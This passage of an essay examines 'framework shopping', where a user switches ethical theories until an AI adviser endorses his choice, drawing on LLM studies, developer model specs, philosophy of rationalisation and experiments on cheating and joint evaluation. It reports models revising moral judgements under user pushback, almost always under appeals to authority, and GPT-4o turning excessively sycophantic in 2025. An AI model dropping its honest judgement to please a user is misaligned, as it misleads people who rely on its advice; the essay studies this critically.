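An AI adviser may also switch theories on its own. Huang and colleagues (March 2026) tracked this in 3,596 answers from GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model worked through a moral question in four steps, and another model divided 100 points among five frameworks for each step. The highest-scoring framework changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time. It stayed the same through all four steps in 16% to 18% of the answers.

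Those figures make the switching sound more chaotic than it was. If the leading framework at each step were drawn at random from five, it would change 80% of the time, and fewer than 1% of answers would keep the same one for all four steps. The top framework at a given step also typically averaged only 24 to 29 points out of 100, compared with 20 in an even split, so many of the switches were probably slight changes of emphasis. All three models leaned towards utilitarianism at the third step, where they were instructed to evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and Huang and colleagues accept that this wording may have prompted it.

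None of this is framework shopping, because there was no preferred verdict to protect and nobody asked the models to reconsider. Accuracy differed little between answers that kept one framework (63.8% correct) and those that changed it at every step (61.8%). The study included no users, so it can't show whether people notice such switches or take advantage of them.

In a study by Huang and colleagues, three trained annotators rated how coherent the answers were. They gave nearly the same average score, about 81 out of 100, to answers that kept one ethical framework and answers that changed frameworks often. Huang and colleagues can't say whether the annotators overlooked the changes or the rating scale was too crude to register them. If readers do overlook them, a user could mistake the one utilitarian paragraph in a mixed answer for the adviser's whole view, particularly if he was hoping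 for that paragraph.

A small test of persuasion is the part of the study closest to framework shopping. Huang and colleagues took 40 answers from Llama and Qwen, half of which kept to one framework while the rest moved between several, and challenged each in three ways. One challenge recast the question in terms of consequences, much as the son does when he types "surely what matters is how everyone ends up?". In response to this challenge, the models revised their judgement in 16 of the 20 cases where they had moved between frameworks and in 8 of the 20 where they had kept to one. Appeals to authority changed the models' judgement almost every time in both groups.

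Each group had only 20 answers, so the exact rates mean little, and a revision could be a softened position as well as a reversal. The models were also older and weaker than the leading chatbots of late 2026. Still, the models revised their answers often enough in both groups to suggest that a shopper wouldn't need to ask some advisers for a new theory by name. If he argued from one, the adviser might adopt it.

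### What the developers' rules ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish accounts of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI revised its account, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

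In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they need it most. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. In the son's case, this suggests that the adviser should ask how his mother would take the move and whether he could find similar work nearer home, and then leave the choice to him.

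Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't be sycophantic" among the rules in the February 2025 version of the Spec, alongside rules about assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. All three were user-level rules, which OpenAI (2025) described as defaults that it expected to help in many cases but not for all users. Mowshowitz reports that users can still explicitly override user-level principles in the current version. A user-level rule against flattery would therefore protect people who get unwanted flattery, but do less for someone who asks for it.

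Anthropic relies more on character than on rules to guide its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training, describes the values and behaviour it intends for them. The central ethical aim is for Claude to be a good, wise and virtuous agent that handles real decisions with judgement and sensitivity, including where people are uncertain or disagree about morality. Anthropic also wants Claude to meet high standards of honesty, and an adviser that endorsed the move only to please the son would presumably fall short of them.

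On contested political and social questions, the constitution asks for "professional reticence", which Lawfare describes as presenting balanced perspectives instead of advocating one. This may not cover a man's promise to his mother. Ethical theories disagree about the promise, but it is a private matter that involves no political parties or campaigns. An adviser that treated it like a dispute over abortion law would lay out the considerations and give no verdict. If the adviser treated it as a personal problem instead, it could give its opinion, and the son could then switch ethical theories to try to change that opinion.

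The constitution also separates sincere claims from what Anthropic calls "performative assertions". Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives playing devil's advocate as an example. Arguing a case from a utilitarian standpoint at a user's request seems to be another, so Claude could do it without dishonesty even if it disagreed with the conclusion. The distinction is sound, but it depends on the user remembering that he asked for a performance. If the son later tells his sister that "the AI said it was fine", he is presenting an argument he requested as the AI's sincere endorsement.

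Published rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. *SpecEval* (2025) cites OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively sycophantic even though a Model Spec against sycophancy was already in force. Anthropic concedes in the preface to *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. Tennant and colleagues found no significant shift in Claude Opus 4.6, which is what Anthropic would want, but they did not investigate the cause. They tested GPT-5.4 Pro months before OpenAI revised its Spec, so their results don't cover models trained on the new version.

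Even a model that followed these principles could help a framework shopper. It could tell the son accurately that a Kantian would forbid the move, that care ethics would too, and that a utilitarian might allow it. It could raise his mother's feelings each time and then respect his right to decide. Each answer would be honest and free of flattery, but he would still get the endorsement he wanted. To do better, the model would have to consider the sequence of questions as well as each answer, and judge whether he changed theories because he had learned something or because he disliked the verdict.

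## Telling a sincere change of framework from rationalisation

Disliking a framework's verdict can be a good reason to give up the framework. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong may realise that her principle forbids a lie that would save a life, and decide that the principle is mistaken. This is part of reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The son in the care-home example could say he did the same when he heard that Kant forbade the move, found that unacceptable, and looked for a better theory.

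### When a disliked verdict counts against a theory

John Rawls, the political philosopher who popularised the method in 1971, allowed revision in both directions. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a course handout, sets out the steps. A person filters her initial moral judgements to get her "considered" judgements, then proposes principles that make sense of these. Where a principle and a considered judgement conflict, she revises one of them. The son's dislike of the Kantian verdict could therefore count against Kant, but the verdict could equally change his mind about the move.

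*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* points out that people readily reject judgements they know to rest on bad information, faulty deductions or personal interest. This filter is the son's main difficulty. He can use his judgement that it is permissible to move his mother against a theory only if that judgement passes the filter, and he can hardly be sure that it does while the job offer is open.

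The son also stops too soon. Rawls asked people to consider every theory to which they could plausibly conform their judgements, along with all the relevant arguments. Nobody finishes that task, so stopping early doesn't prove bad faith. But according to an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the process ends when a person is no longer inclined to revise her judgements, principles or theories. The son stops when one theory gives the answer he wants to one question, and he might want to revise that theory as soon as he applied it to another.

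Liu and colleagues argue that moral flexibility is useful, which gives the son a different defence. They think that no objective standard makes one way of representing an event better than another. They also find moral particularism, the view that the same feature can matter in one case and not in another, more compatible with human psychology than a fixed set of principles. This is a reason to expect people to use different frameworks for different cases, but the son uses three for the same case, with the same facts, in one sitting. The flexibility that Liu and colleagues describe also includes sensitivity to how someone words a question, so a shift can be normal without having a good reason behind it.

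Pluralists defend using several theories, even within one case. Levine, in *why ambitious ethical theories don't serve applied ethics*, describes the view that there are many kinds of good thing, that they conflict, and that each theory tends to illuminate one of them. *An Alternative to the Orthodoxy in Animal Ethics?* quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who saw a moral principle as a tool for analysing a particular situation rather than a command. *Biases in bioethics* lists "theory dominance" as a bias, in which one theory governs an analysis and crowds out other perspectives.

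On this view, the son was right to consult utilitarianism. His mistake was to discard what he had learned from the other two theories, because the promise and his mother's dependence still count even if a utilitarian would permit the move. The bioethics review adds that an analysis under one openly declared theory isn't biased, but drawing a general conclusion from it may be. He could honestly tell his sister that a utilitarian would allow the move, but not that it is ethically permissible overall.

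### How a wish can steer the search

Rationalisation is offering reasons for a conclusion reached on other grounds. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) define it more narrowly in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*. On their definition, a person rationalises when a factor that is poor evidence for a conclusion, such as self-interest, leads her to favour it and then biases her search for reasons.

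In one example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that some of last week's papers were wet, and that almost everyone keeps such mistakes. If someone else had received the extra money, she would have thought it plainly wrong for them to keep it.

Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion can be reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that someone who is rightly confident that it is wrong to kill a person for his organs may then look for an argument that explains why. In the son's case, a theory should fit his conclusion if his confidence comes from years of looking after his mother and knowing what she now needs, but it doesn't have to if his confidence comes from the job.

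Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2018) compare rationalisation to crime because both need a motive and an opportunity. They argue that ethics provides plenty of each. In their earlier paper, they imagine a professional ethicist who wants to steal a library book and can find a superficially plausible justification under half a dozen theories. An AI adviser gives the same opportunity to people who have never studied ethics.

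Gentile (2011), in *Giving Voice To Values*, recounts a chief executive's story about a business graduate who said his ethics class had taught him to work out what he wanted to do and then pick the ethical model that best supported it. Gentile thought the executive was teasing her, but saw some truth in the story. Von Kriegstein (2022), in *The Moral Vocabulary Approach*, reports that some of his students assumed a choice was acceptable as long as any one of the theories they had studied could justify it, which is very close to framework shopping. Neither teacher counted how many students reasoned this way.

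Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that why someone holds a moral view matters even when their argument seems good, because the quality of a moral argument is hard to judge and a biased search usually leaves people more confident than they should be. Rationalisation also makes criticism pointless. If the son's sister refuted his utilitarian argument, he would look for another one, because that argument was never what convinced him.

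### Four questions about a switch

Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two tests for rationalisation. The first is whether the person would have stayed about as confident if her reasons had not been available. The second is whether she would have found those reasons good enough if she had not wanted the conclusion. They treat the answers as symptoms rather than proof, since a rationaliser may give up when she finds nothing plausible, or may happen upon reasons that would satisfy anyone. Four similar questions can be asked about a change of framework.

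To test whether the son's change of framework is sincere, the adviser can ask what he would say to a neighbour who had made the same promise and received the same offer. If he would tell the neighbour to stay, he probably rejects Kant's verdict because he wants the job himself. This is more revealing than asking whether he would have switched if the verdict had been welcome. He would not have, but neither would the woman who gave up her principle about lying, since she had no reason to revise it until it gave an answer she couldn't accept.

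One sign of a sincere change is that the user can give a reason for it that doesn't mention the verdict. The son might say that the Kantian test depends too much on how a person words his principle, which is a real criticism that he could have made before he asked. However, an adviser will supply such criticisms on request, so having one is weak evidence of sincerity. Requiring such a reason is also too strict, because in reflective equilibrium a verdict can itself be the reason for the switch. For example, it is reasonable to argue that a theory must be wrong if it forbids lying to save a life.

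One sign of a sincere change is that the user accepts the new framework's unwelcome verdicts on other questions. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that well-off people should give most of their wealth to charity, and a utilitarian son would have to take that seriously when his new salary arrived. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that few of the philosophers Singer convinced had wanted to be convinced, which makes their change of mind look sincere.

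A person can accept a verdict and still fail to act on it. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) describes a woman who concludes that she ought to be a vegetarian but still orders the roast beef. The son could likewise keep his money and be a sincere but weak-willed utilitarian. He would find it harder to explain why utilitarianism applies to his promise but not to his salary.

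One test is whether the user would accept the framework if he were the one harmed. The son can picture himself old and frail while his own child breaks the same promise for a job abroad. This may reveal that the user gives his own interests extra weight, but it can mislead. A patient who loses a transplant to someone in greater need may resent a fair decision. A man who would happily live in a care home may wrongly assume that his mother would too. Players in the harvesting game dropped principles that no longer helped them, which suggests that people may also be poor judges of what they would accept.

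| Question | What an adviser could observe | What it could not observe |
|---|---|---|
| Would he have switched after a welcome verdict? | Whether each switch followed a refusal, if he stayed in one conversation; what he would tell the neighbour | What he would have done after a permission |
| Can he give a reason apart from the verdict? | Whether he gives one, and whether he raised it before he knew the verdict | Whether that reason moved him |
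| Will he accept unwelcome verdicts elsewhere? | What he says about a second case | Whether he lives by his answer |
| Would he accept it if he were harmed? | What he says he would accept | How he would feel in his mother's place |

An adviser that knew the user better could observe more. O'Neill and colleagues discuss systems that would learn a person's values from surveys, past choices and feedback, and then check whether a new judgement fits his deeper commitments. Such a system might know that the son had always condemned people who broke promises to their parents. But it would need a detailed record of his moral life, and they count reliance on such sensitive data among the main problems with these assistants. They also mention a simpler adviser, proposed by Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, that asks the user set questions. One is whether the act would cross a line that he had promised himself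 or someone else not to cross. The son would have to answer yes whichever theory he chose.

The son can't settle the matter by examining himself either. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite research showing that people tend to think themselves less biased than others. Someone who checks his own reasoning for bias and finds none may become more confident even though he is still biased.

### A sincere user who fails and a rationaliser who passes

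Suppose a daughter made the same promise, and her mother now has dementia and has twice wandered into traffic. The daughter has no job offer. An adviser that applies Kant strictly tells her to keep her word. She finds this absurd, asks what a utilitarian would say, is told she may break the promise, and stops asking.

She would not have switched after a welcome verdict, her only reason for switching is that the verdict was absurd, and she does not intend to give most of her income to charity. She passes only the question about being harmed, because she would want her own children to keep her safe. An adviser that counted her answers would wrongly class her as a rationaliser. Her conviction that her mother must not come to harm is the kind of considered judgement that should count against a theory.

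For a false negative, suppose the son passes every question but is still rationalising. He has doubted for years that promises bind people when circumstances change. He already gives away a tenth of his income and agrees that he should give more. He would tell the neighbour to go, and he would want his own children to take a job like this one. All of this is true, but none of it is why he thinks he may move his mother. He wants the job, and if these reasons had failed he would have asked the adviser for others. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *What is "Rationalization"?*, argues that even a sound justification can be a rationalisation if the person's goals in using it are wrong.

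The son may also stop rationalising without anyone noticing. In what Schwitzgebel and Ellis call basis shifting, a person starts out biased, happens to find fully satisfactory grounds for his view, and comes to hold it because of them. The son could tell the adviser exactly the same thing before and after this change. Together, two refusals and one permission are evidence against the move, whatever made him keep asking.

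### Whether to choose a theory at all

The philosopher Rob Lawlor thinks people should seldom start from a theory. In *Moral theories in teaching applied ethics* (2007), which discusses short courses for future professionals such as doctors, he feared that students who learn to apply theories to cases will slide into "a particularly crude form of relativism", in which a Kantian says one thing, a consequentialist says another, and each student decides which to be. If ethics were no more than that, the son would have done nothing wrong, because his third choice of theory would be as good as his first.

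Lawlor also thought the method worked backwards. A physicist who wants to understand motion should study motion rather than wait for a theory of everything. Similarly, nearly everyone agrees that a surgeon shouldn't kill a healthy person and use the organs to save two others, while philosophers still disagree about the theory that would explain why. Lawlor preferred to argue about each issue directly, as Judith Jarvis Thomson did when she compared pregnancy to waking up connected to a sick violinist who needs your kidneys. On this approach, the son would ask whether his promise still binds him now that his mother's needs have changed, and whether she would release him from it.

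David Benatar replied in *Moral theories may have some role in teaching applied ethics* (2007) that Lawlor had overlooked at least two uses of theory. Lawlor summarises and answers his points in *Against moral theories* (2008). The first use is to help students recognise the theories they already rely on without realising it. For example, students who oppose a ban on abortion because it would lead to backstreet abortions can recognise their argument as consequentialist if they know what consequentialism is, and know that others dispute that approach. The second is to let students practise reasoning on theories, which they are less defensive about than practical issues. As for relativism, Benatar thought students would see that they didn't know enough to choose a theory, and that a disagreement doesn't make every view correct.

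Lawlor answered that a teacher can expose a hidden assumption just by asking whether consequences are the only thing that matters. He also thought that students who felt unable to choose between theories would report what each one implied and then give up. In *Teaching moral theories is an option*, Benatar (2009) pointed out that he had never said theories were the only way to get these benefits. Their views were closer than this exchange suggests, because Benatar (2006) had already written in *Teaching Ethics for Everyday* that people don't usually need to settle questions of theory to reach practical conclusions, and he gave his own practical ethics students only a very brief overview of the theories.

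Ben Saunders came closest to describing framework shopping. In a passage that BMJ's *Teaching, Application and Theory* (2010) quotes, he worried that students might pick among theories to justify "whatever it was that one wanted to do anyway". He blamed the order of teaching rather than the theories, and proposed starting with particular problems and building up towards a theory. The BMJ post agreed that this was a risk, but argued that expecting medical students to build a theory in a few tutorials was wildly optimistic, and suggested teaching them critical thinking instead.

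Saunders's order would help the son if he had worked out his views on promises before he had one to break. But when he comes to the adviser, he already has a promise he wants to break.

### Arguing from considerations

Lawlor suggested discussing utilitarian and deontological considerations instead of whole theories, and an AI adviser could do the same. It would tell the son that his promise and his mother's reliance on it count against the move, and that a good home, his career and the people his work would help count in favour. He could no longer dismiss the promise by changing theories, and would have to argue that something outweighs it, a claim his sister could dispute.

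His wish could still affect how much weight he gives each consideration. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a 2002 experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner in which people assessed college applicants who had either good test scores and mediocre school records or the reverse. Participants who had scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to rank as more important whichever of the two a Black applicant had done worse on. Both criteria are reasonable, and participants didn't need an ethical theory to choose between them.

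Small biases in weighing can also compound. Suppose an unbiased person who considered five separate questions about the move would give even odds that it is acceptable. If the son's wish makes him 1.2 times too favourable on each question, his odds come to 1.2^5, or about 2.5 to 1 (a probability of 71%), though no single step would look unreasonable to him or to the adviser.

When von Kriegstein simply dropped theories from his teaching, discussions became livelier, but many students uncritically accepted whatever framework a reading's author had assumed. This supports Benatar's point about hidden assumptions, and the same could happen with an AI adviser. If an adviser has weighed only consequences when it says "on balance, you may move her", a user who has never heard of consequentialism may not notice.

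When von Kriegstein taught ethical theories, students often seemed to choose whichever gave the most straightforward answer. He had more success with a primer on moral concepts such as rights, duties and consequences, which students then applied to a true-crime podcast. Most defended views they really held, and he thought their arguments were stronger. These are one teacher's impressions, and a student can sincerely hold a convenient view.

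An adviser that avoids theories also loses one way of checking the son's sincerity. If he says he is a utilitarian, it can ask whether he accepts what utilitarians say about his salary. If he says only that this promise matters less than this job, he hasn't committed himself to anything else. Lawlor would compare a person's views on two cases, so that the person has to give one up or explain the difference. The adviser could ask the son how much a promise should count when somebody else wants to break it, though he could answer, sometimes correctly, that the two promises are not alike.

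## Flagging disagreement and showing every framework's verdict

An adviser that answers questions one framework at a time can still disclose that the frameworks disagree. It can flag the disagreement in a short statement beside one framework's verdict, or it can display every framework's verdict at once. Either would tell the son in the care-home example that three of the five theories forbid the move, and which theories permit it. No published experiment appears to have tested these designs on people who want a particular verdict, so the evidence comes from research on news reports, dice, consumer goods and chatbots that discuss politics.

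### When a flag should appear

To flag a disagreement, the adviser must work out the other frameworks' verdicts, even if it shows only one. The simplest rule is to flag any disagreement. Suppose, as before, that each framework independently permits an acceptable act 80% of the time and an unacceptable one 30% of the time. When one framework endorses an acceptable act, the chance that the other four all permit it is 0.8^4, or 41%, so this rule would flag 59% of such endorsements. Stricter rules, which require more frameworks to disagree, are better at separating acceptable acts from unacceptable ones.

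| The flag appears if | Endorsements flagged, acceptable act | Endorsements flagged, unacceptable act | Probability that a flagged act is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the other four forbids it | 59% | 99% | 61% |
| At least two forbid it | 18% | 92% | 34% |
| At least three forbid it | 3% | 65% | 10% |

The last column starts from even odds, and an endorsement alone, without information about the other theories, would give 73%. Requiring two refusals looks like the best compromise, because it misses only 8% of the endorsements that most need a flag and leaves most of the harmless ones unflagged. Real theories partly agree, so real flags would be rarer than shown here and each would be less informative.

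The trigger also depends on how consistent the adviser's verdicts are. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested ten configurations of five models on 100 scenarios, three times each, and had them name the framework they were using. Between runs, a configuration's yes-or-no judgement changed on at most 7 scenarios, but its framework label changed on 4 to 22. A trigger should therefore compare verdicts and ignore framework labels. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the format of the request also affects which verdict a model reaches, so two companies that format requests differently could flag different cases.

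The model could instead decide when to flag disagreement by estimating whether a question is contested, which would take less compute than running each framework. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) gives a reason to avoid this. It found that models matched human judgements where people largely agreed, but missed much of the spread of opinion where people disagreed most, which is where a flag would matter. However, the study measured disagreement between people, and ethical theories may disagree about different cases.

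Whether to flag disagreement is harder to decide when the adviser refuses. If it flagged only endorsements, it would tell the daughter whose mother wanders into traffic that Kantian ethics forbids breaking her promise, and she would never learn that other theories permit it. But if it also flagged refusals, the son would learn from his first refusal that utilitarianism and social contract theory permit the move, which would save him a question. Leaving out the theories' names would hardly slow him down, because he could ask for them.

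### Writing the flag

When the son asks for the utilitarian verdict, the adviser could reply:

> A utilitarian would probably permit the move if the home is good. Kantian ethics, care ethics and virtue ethics would forbid it, mainly because you promised and your mother has relied on that promise. Social contract theory would probably permit it.

This gives him the count and the main reason for the refusals, and makes the endorsement depend on a fact he can check. The shorter "Other ethical theories may disagree" would give him very little information about this act, because it is true of nearly every contested act.

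The flag should come in the same message as the verdict, since he may close the conversation once he has his answer. A stronger version would make him open the refusals before he could read the endorsement. *Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a search tool from 2021 that worked similarly. It warned users that some results might reinforce their opinions and hid those results until users acted to reveal them.

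People may stop reading a flag that appears too often, as they might a cookie notice. On the same assumptions, a flag that appears whenever any frameworks disagree would accompany 67% of verdicts on acceptable acts and 83% of verdicts on unacceptable ones. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of chatbots that present several voices, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) call a related risk "persona fatigue". Users may learn to expect a dissenting voice and discount it, though how quickly this happens is unknown. A flag that gives different reasons in each case might hold attention longer than a fixed sentence, but that is a guess.

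### How people take news of disagreement

A flag can also make a lopsided question look balanced. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) gave participants a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some participants also read comments from two experts who disagreed. Those who read the comments distinguished less clearly between issues on which the experts mostly agreed and issues on which they were divided, even though they also had the count. According to *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*, one of the issues was whether a carbon tax is an efficient way to cut emissions. Of the experts, 93 agreed that it is, five were uncertain and two disagreed.

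*The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (Northwestern University, 2021) describes a similar finding about climate change by Megan Imundo and David Rapp. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert consensus even when the consensus view appeared beside it, and the contrarian's expertise made no difference. Some participants then read a statement of where the weight of evidence lay, which seemed to help.

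Suppose four theories forbid an act and one permits it. A flag that presents one argument for each side could leave the user thinking that ethics is evenly divided. These studies suggest giving the count as well, perhaps after the arguments, though it may not fully correct that impression. The parallel is loose, however, because a count of climate scientists is good evidence about the climate, while ethical theories are not experts who have examined the same data.

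People also need an explanation of why the theories disagree. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, surveyed Americans about possible causes of expert disputes, such as bias, incompetence and the complexity of the world. A user who attributes moral disagreement to complexity may think more carefully, while one who concludes that ethicists are just expressing their prejudices may feel free to do as he likes, which is close to the crude relativism that Lawlor feared in his students.

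Opposing arguments can change people's moral judgements. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed their judgement of a trolley dilemma after reading a model's counterarguments, though they had no stake in the answer. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. In an exploratory reading of the conversations, moderates seemed the easiest to persuade, while some people with extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. If this pattern also holds when the stakes are personal, flagging disagreement would work best on undecided users, who need it least.

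### Seeing outcomes that don't count

Showing every framework's verdict puts any endorsement beside the refusals. The son would see two permissions and three prohibitions in one reply, and on the earlier assumptions the probability that the move is acceptable would fall to 14%. The danger is that he would also get both permissions without asking for them, when finding even one would otherwise have taken him three questions.

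Experiments with dice suggest what a user might do with every framework's verdict. Shalvi, Dana and colleagues (2011), in *Justified ethicality*, had people roll a die under a cup, where nobody else could see it, and paid them more for reporting a higher number. Only the first roll counted, but some participants rolled three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair. Their reports looked as if they had picked the highest of the three. Participants who saw only one roll lied less. Seeing a better roll that didn't count also made lying about the first one seem less unethical. The chance of seeing at least one five or six rises from 33% with one roll to 70% with three, and consulting more theories similarly gives a user more chances to find an excuse.

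Those participants had rolled the extra numbers themselves, much as framework shoppers ask for each verdict themselves. In *What Provides Justification for Cheating*, Bassarak, Leib and colleagues (2017) tested whether rolling the extra numbers oneself mattered. They paid 181 German students one euro for each point they reported for their first roll. All the students saw three rolls, but only some rolled the second and third themselves.

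| Who made the second and third rolls | Students | Felt they owned those rolls (1 to 6) | Average first roll reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 60 | 3.67 | 4.35 |
| Someone else, using the student's die | 61 | 2.13 | 4.23 |
| Someone else, using another die | 60 | 2.60 | 4.43 |

Honest reports would average 3.5, and always reporting the highest of three rolls would average 4.96. All three groups averaged a little over halfway between these figures and did not differ significantly. Bassarak and colleagues concluded that seeing a desirable outcome is enough. This would mean that verdicts the son is shown without asking give him as good an excuse as verdicts he searched for.

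The experiment supports that conclusion only weakly. The first two groups differed by 0.12 points, with a margin of error of about 0.6 either way, so producing the rolls could still matter a good deal. Nobody saw just one roll, so the study can't show that extra rolls increased lying at all. The students also reported their second and third rolls, and those who reported higher ones did not report higher first rolls. If they had been reporting the highest roll they saw as their first, the two reports should have risen together, unless they misreported the extra rolls as well.

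Bassarak and colleagues cite two 2016 studies that give better support for the original finding. Gächter and Schulz found that reports in different countries fit the highest of three rolls, and Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond found more cheating among people who were told to test the die first.

The analogy with ethics is imperfect. The students knew that only the first roll counted, so reporting another was a lie. No rule specifies which theory the son must use, so he can adopt the permissive one without saying anything false, and he may find this easier than the students found misreporting a roll. On the other hand, the utilitarian argument about his mother's care may be a good reason to move her, whereas a five on the third roll has no bearing on the first. Most people would also find it harder to break a promise to their mother than to take a few euros from an experimenter.

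The low rolls stayed in view throughout these experiments and didn't keep people honest, which makes it less likely that visible refusals will restrain a shopper. A determined shopper would probably find a permission anyway, so showing every verdict does little harm in his case. It does more harm to a user who would have accepted the first refusal but now sees that utilitarianism would permit the act, and more good to one whose first question happened to bring an endorsement and who now sees that other frameworks disagree.

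### Seeing options side by side

The main evidence that a display could restrain people comes from research on joint evaluation, in which people judge options side by side instead of one at a time. *Sweatshop labor is wrong unless the shoes are cute* (Paharia, Vohs and Deshpandé, 2013) begins by showing that people excuse bad labour practices when they stand to gain. In an experiment with 120 students, some were told that Caribbean resorts may treat staff badly. Students who imagined going on the holiday themselves agreed more with economic defences of sweatshops (4.09 on a seven-point scale) than those who imagined only their friends going (3.09). In a second experiment, 137 adults agreed more with these defences after imagining buying running shoes at a 75% discount (3.07) than at a 5% discount (2.22).

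Finding an excuse seems to take effort. When students had to keep a seven-digit number in mind, agreement among those imagining their own holiday fell from 3.63 to 2.78, while the number made no difference to those imagining their friends' holiday. An AI adviser could remove the need for this effort by supplying a justification when a user is too tired or busy to build one.

The researchers then tested joint evaluation on 142 people. Participants read that Apple or Hewlett-Packard was putting so much pressure on factories in China that they forced staff into long hours and unsafe conditions. The text described Apple's terms as far worse than the industry average and Hewlett-Packard's as better than average. Judged alone, the two companies seemed about equally unethical, at 4.31 for Apple and 4.20 for Hewlett-Packard on a seven-point scale. Judged together, Apple's rating rose to 5.15, while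 Hewlett-Packard's hardly changed, at 4.38.

One explanation is that people liked Apple and judged it leniently until the comparison made this difficult. Another is that people who read about only one company had nothing to compare it with. A small pretest favours the first. With the companies' names removed, the company with Apple's practices scored 5.89 whether people judged it alone or beside the other, though only 20 people rated the companies separately and nine rated both.

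A further experiment measured beforehand how much its 117 participants liked Apple. Among those who read about Apple alone, people who liked it more judged it more leniently (standardised coefficient 0.33). Among those who compared the two companies, the link between liking Apple and favouring it was 0.15 and not significant. Paharia and colleagues took this to mean that joint evaluation leaves less room for motivated reasoning. But the comparison group had only 39 people, too few to rule out a link as strong as the one in the other group, and its members answered a different question, about which company was worse. They again judged Apple the worse of the two, which repeated the main result.

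These experiments compared two companies, whereas a full display compares five verdicts on one act. Hewlett-Packard's better record showed that Apple could have behaved better, but a Kantian prohibition doesn't show the son a better option. A display closer to the experiments would give every theory's verdict on both the move and an alternative, such as looking for similar work nearer home. If every theory permitted the alternative but only some permitted the move, he would have to explain why he still preferred to break his promise.

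Joint evaluation also made people care more about a programme to improve factory conditions (5.77 for those who compared the companies, against 5.05 for those who read about Apple alone). Within the comparison group, those who liked Apple most cared most about the programme. Perhaps those who could no longer excuse the company wanted it to make amends. Similarly, a son who had seen three refusals beside his endorsement might still move his mother but visit her more often, which would be a modest gain.

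### Chatbots that present several perspectives

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* found that people who saw several moral replies at once did not simply pick the one that agreed with them. The study measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them replies from three advisers side by side on each of eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the decision that the participant's values supported and argued from those values. Another recommended the same decision for other reasons. The third argued from the participant's values to the opposite decision. When participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar dilemma, they picked the third 40% of the time and the other two 31% and 29% of the time.

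This is only mild encouragement for a full display, because the preference for dissent was slight. Two of the three advisers recommended the favoured decision, and together they received 60% of the choices, compared with the 67% expected if people had chosen at random. The lone dissenter may also have stood out because the other two agreed. Participants were choosing an adviser, not deciding what to do, and the researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they wanted. The preference for the dissenter disappeared when participants later chose among the same advisers for new tasks, such as drafting a message or acting on their behalf.

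Presenting both sides may also change fewer minds than open disagreement does. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people prepare for an online discussion of a social issue by talking to a chatbot. People whose chatbot opposed them throughout were significantly more likely to change their opinions than those whose chatbot agreed with them or gave arguments for both sides, but they trusted it less. If users respond to a display of every framework's verdict the way participants responded to the balanced chatbot, it might sway them less than an adviser that argued against them. Changing an opinion doesn't necessarily improve it, however, and the three groups averaged fewer than 30 people.

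Turning the perspectives into characters who argue may not help much. Shi and colleagues compared a debate between several AI personas with a plainer system that retrieved evidence for and against a claim, using eye tracking to measure what participants read. The debate drew no more attention to opposing views and changed beliefs no more than the plainer system did. It did help somewhat with people who had a strong general tendency to favour confirming information, and who otherwise looked less at opposing views. But people who already knew a topic well paid less attention to opposing views in the debate. This is discouraging for the son, because he knows his own case better than any adviser could.

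Two-sided formats do better when a question has a checkable answer. Rahman (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4% to 10% more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after hearing from a single AI adviser. Even people who began with mistaken beliefs improved somewhat. A debater can correct an opponent's misstated fact about a vaccine but can't prove that the opponent has given too little weight to a promise.

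Most of these studies measured opinions or choices between advisers. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants found AI advisers more convincing and trustworthy than human ones, yet they donated about the same amount of real money whether they had talked to an AI, a person or no adviser at all. A display might therefore change how the son feels about the move without changing whether he makes it.

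### Number, order and wording

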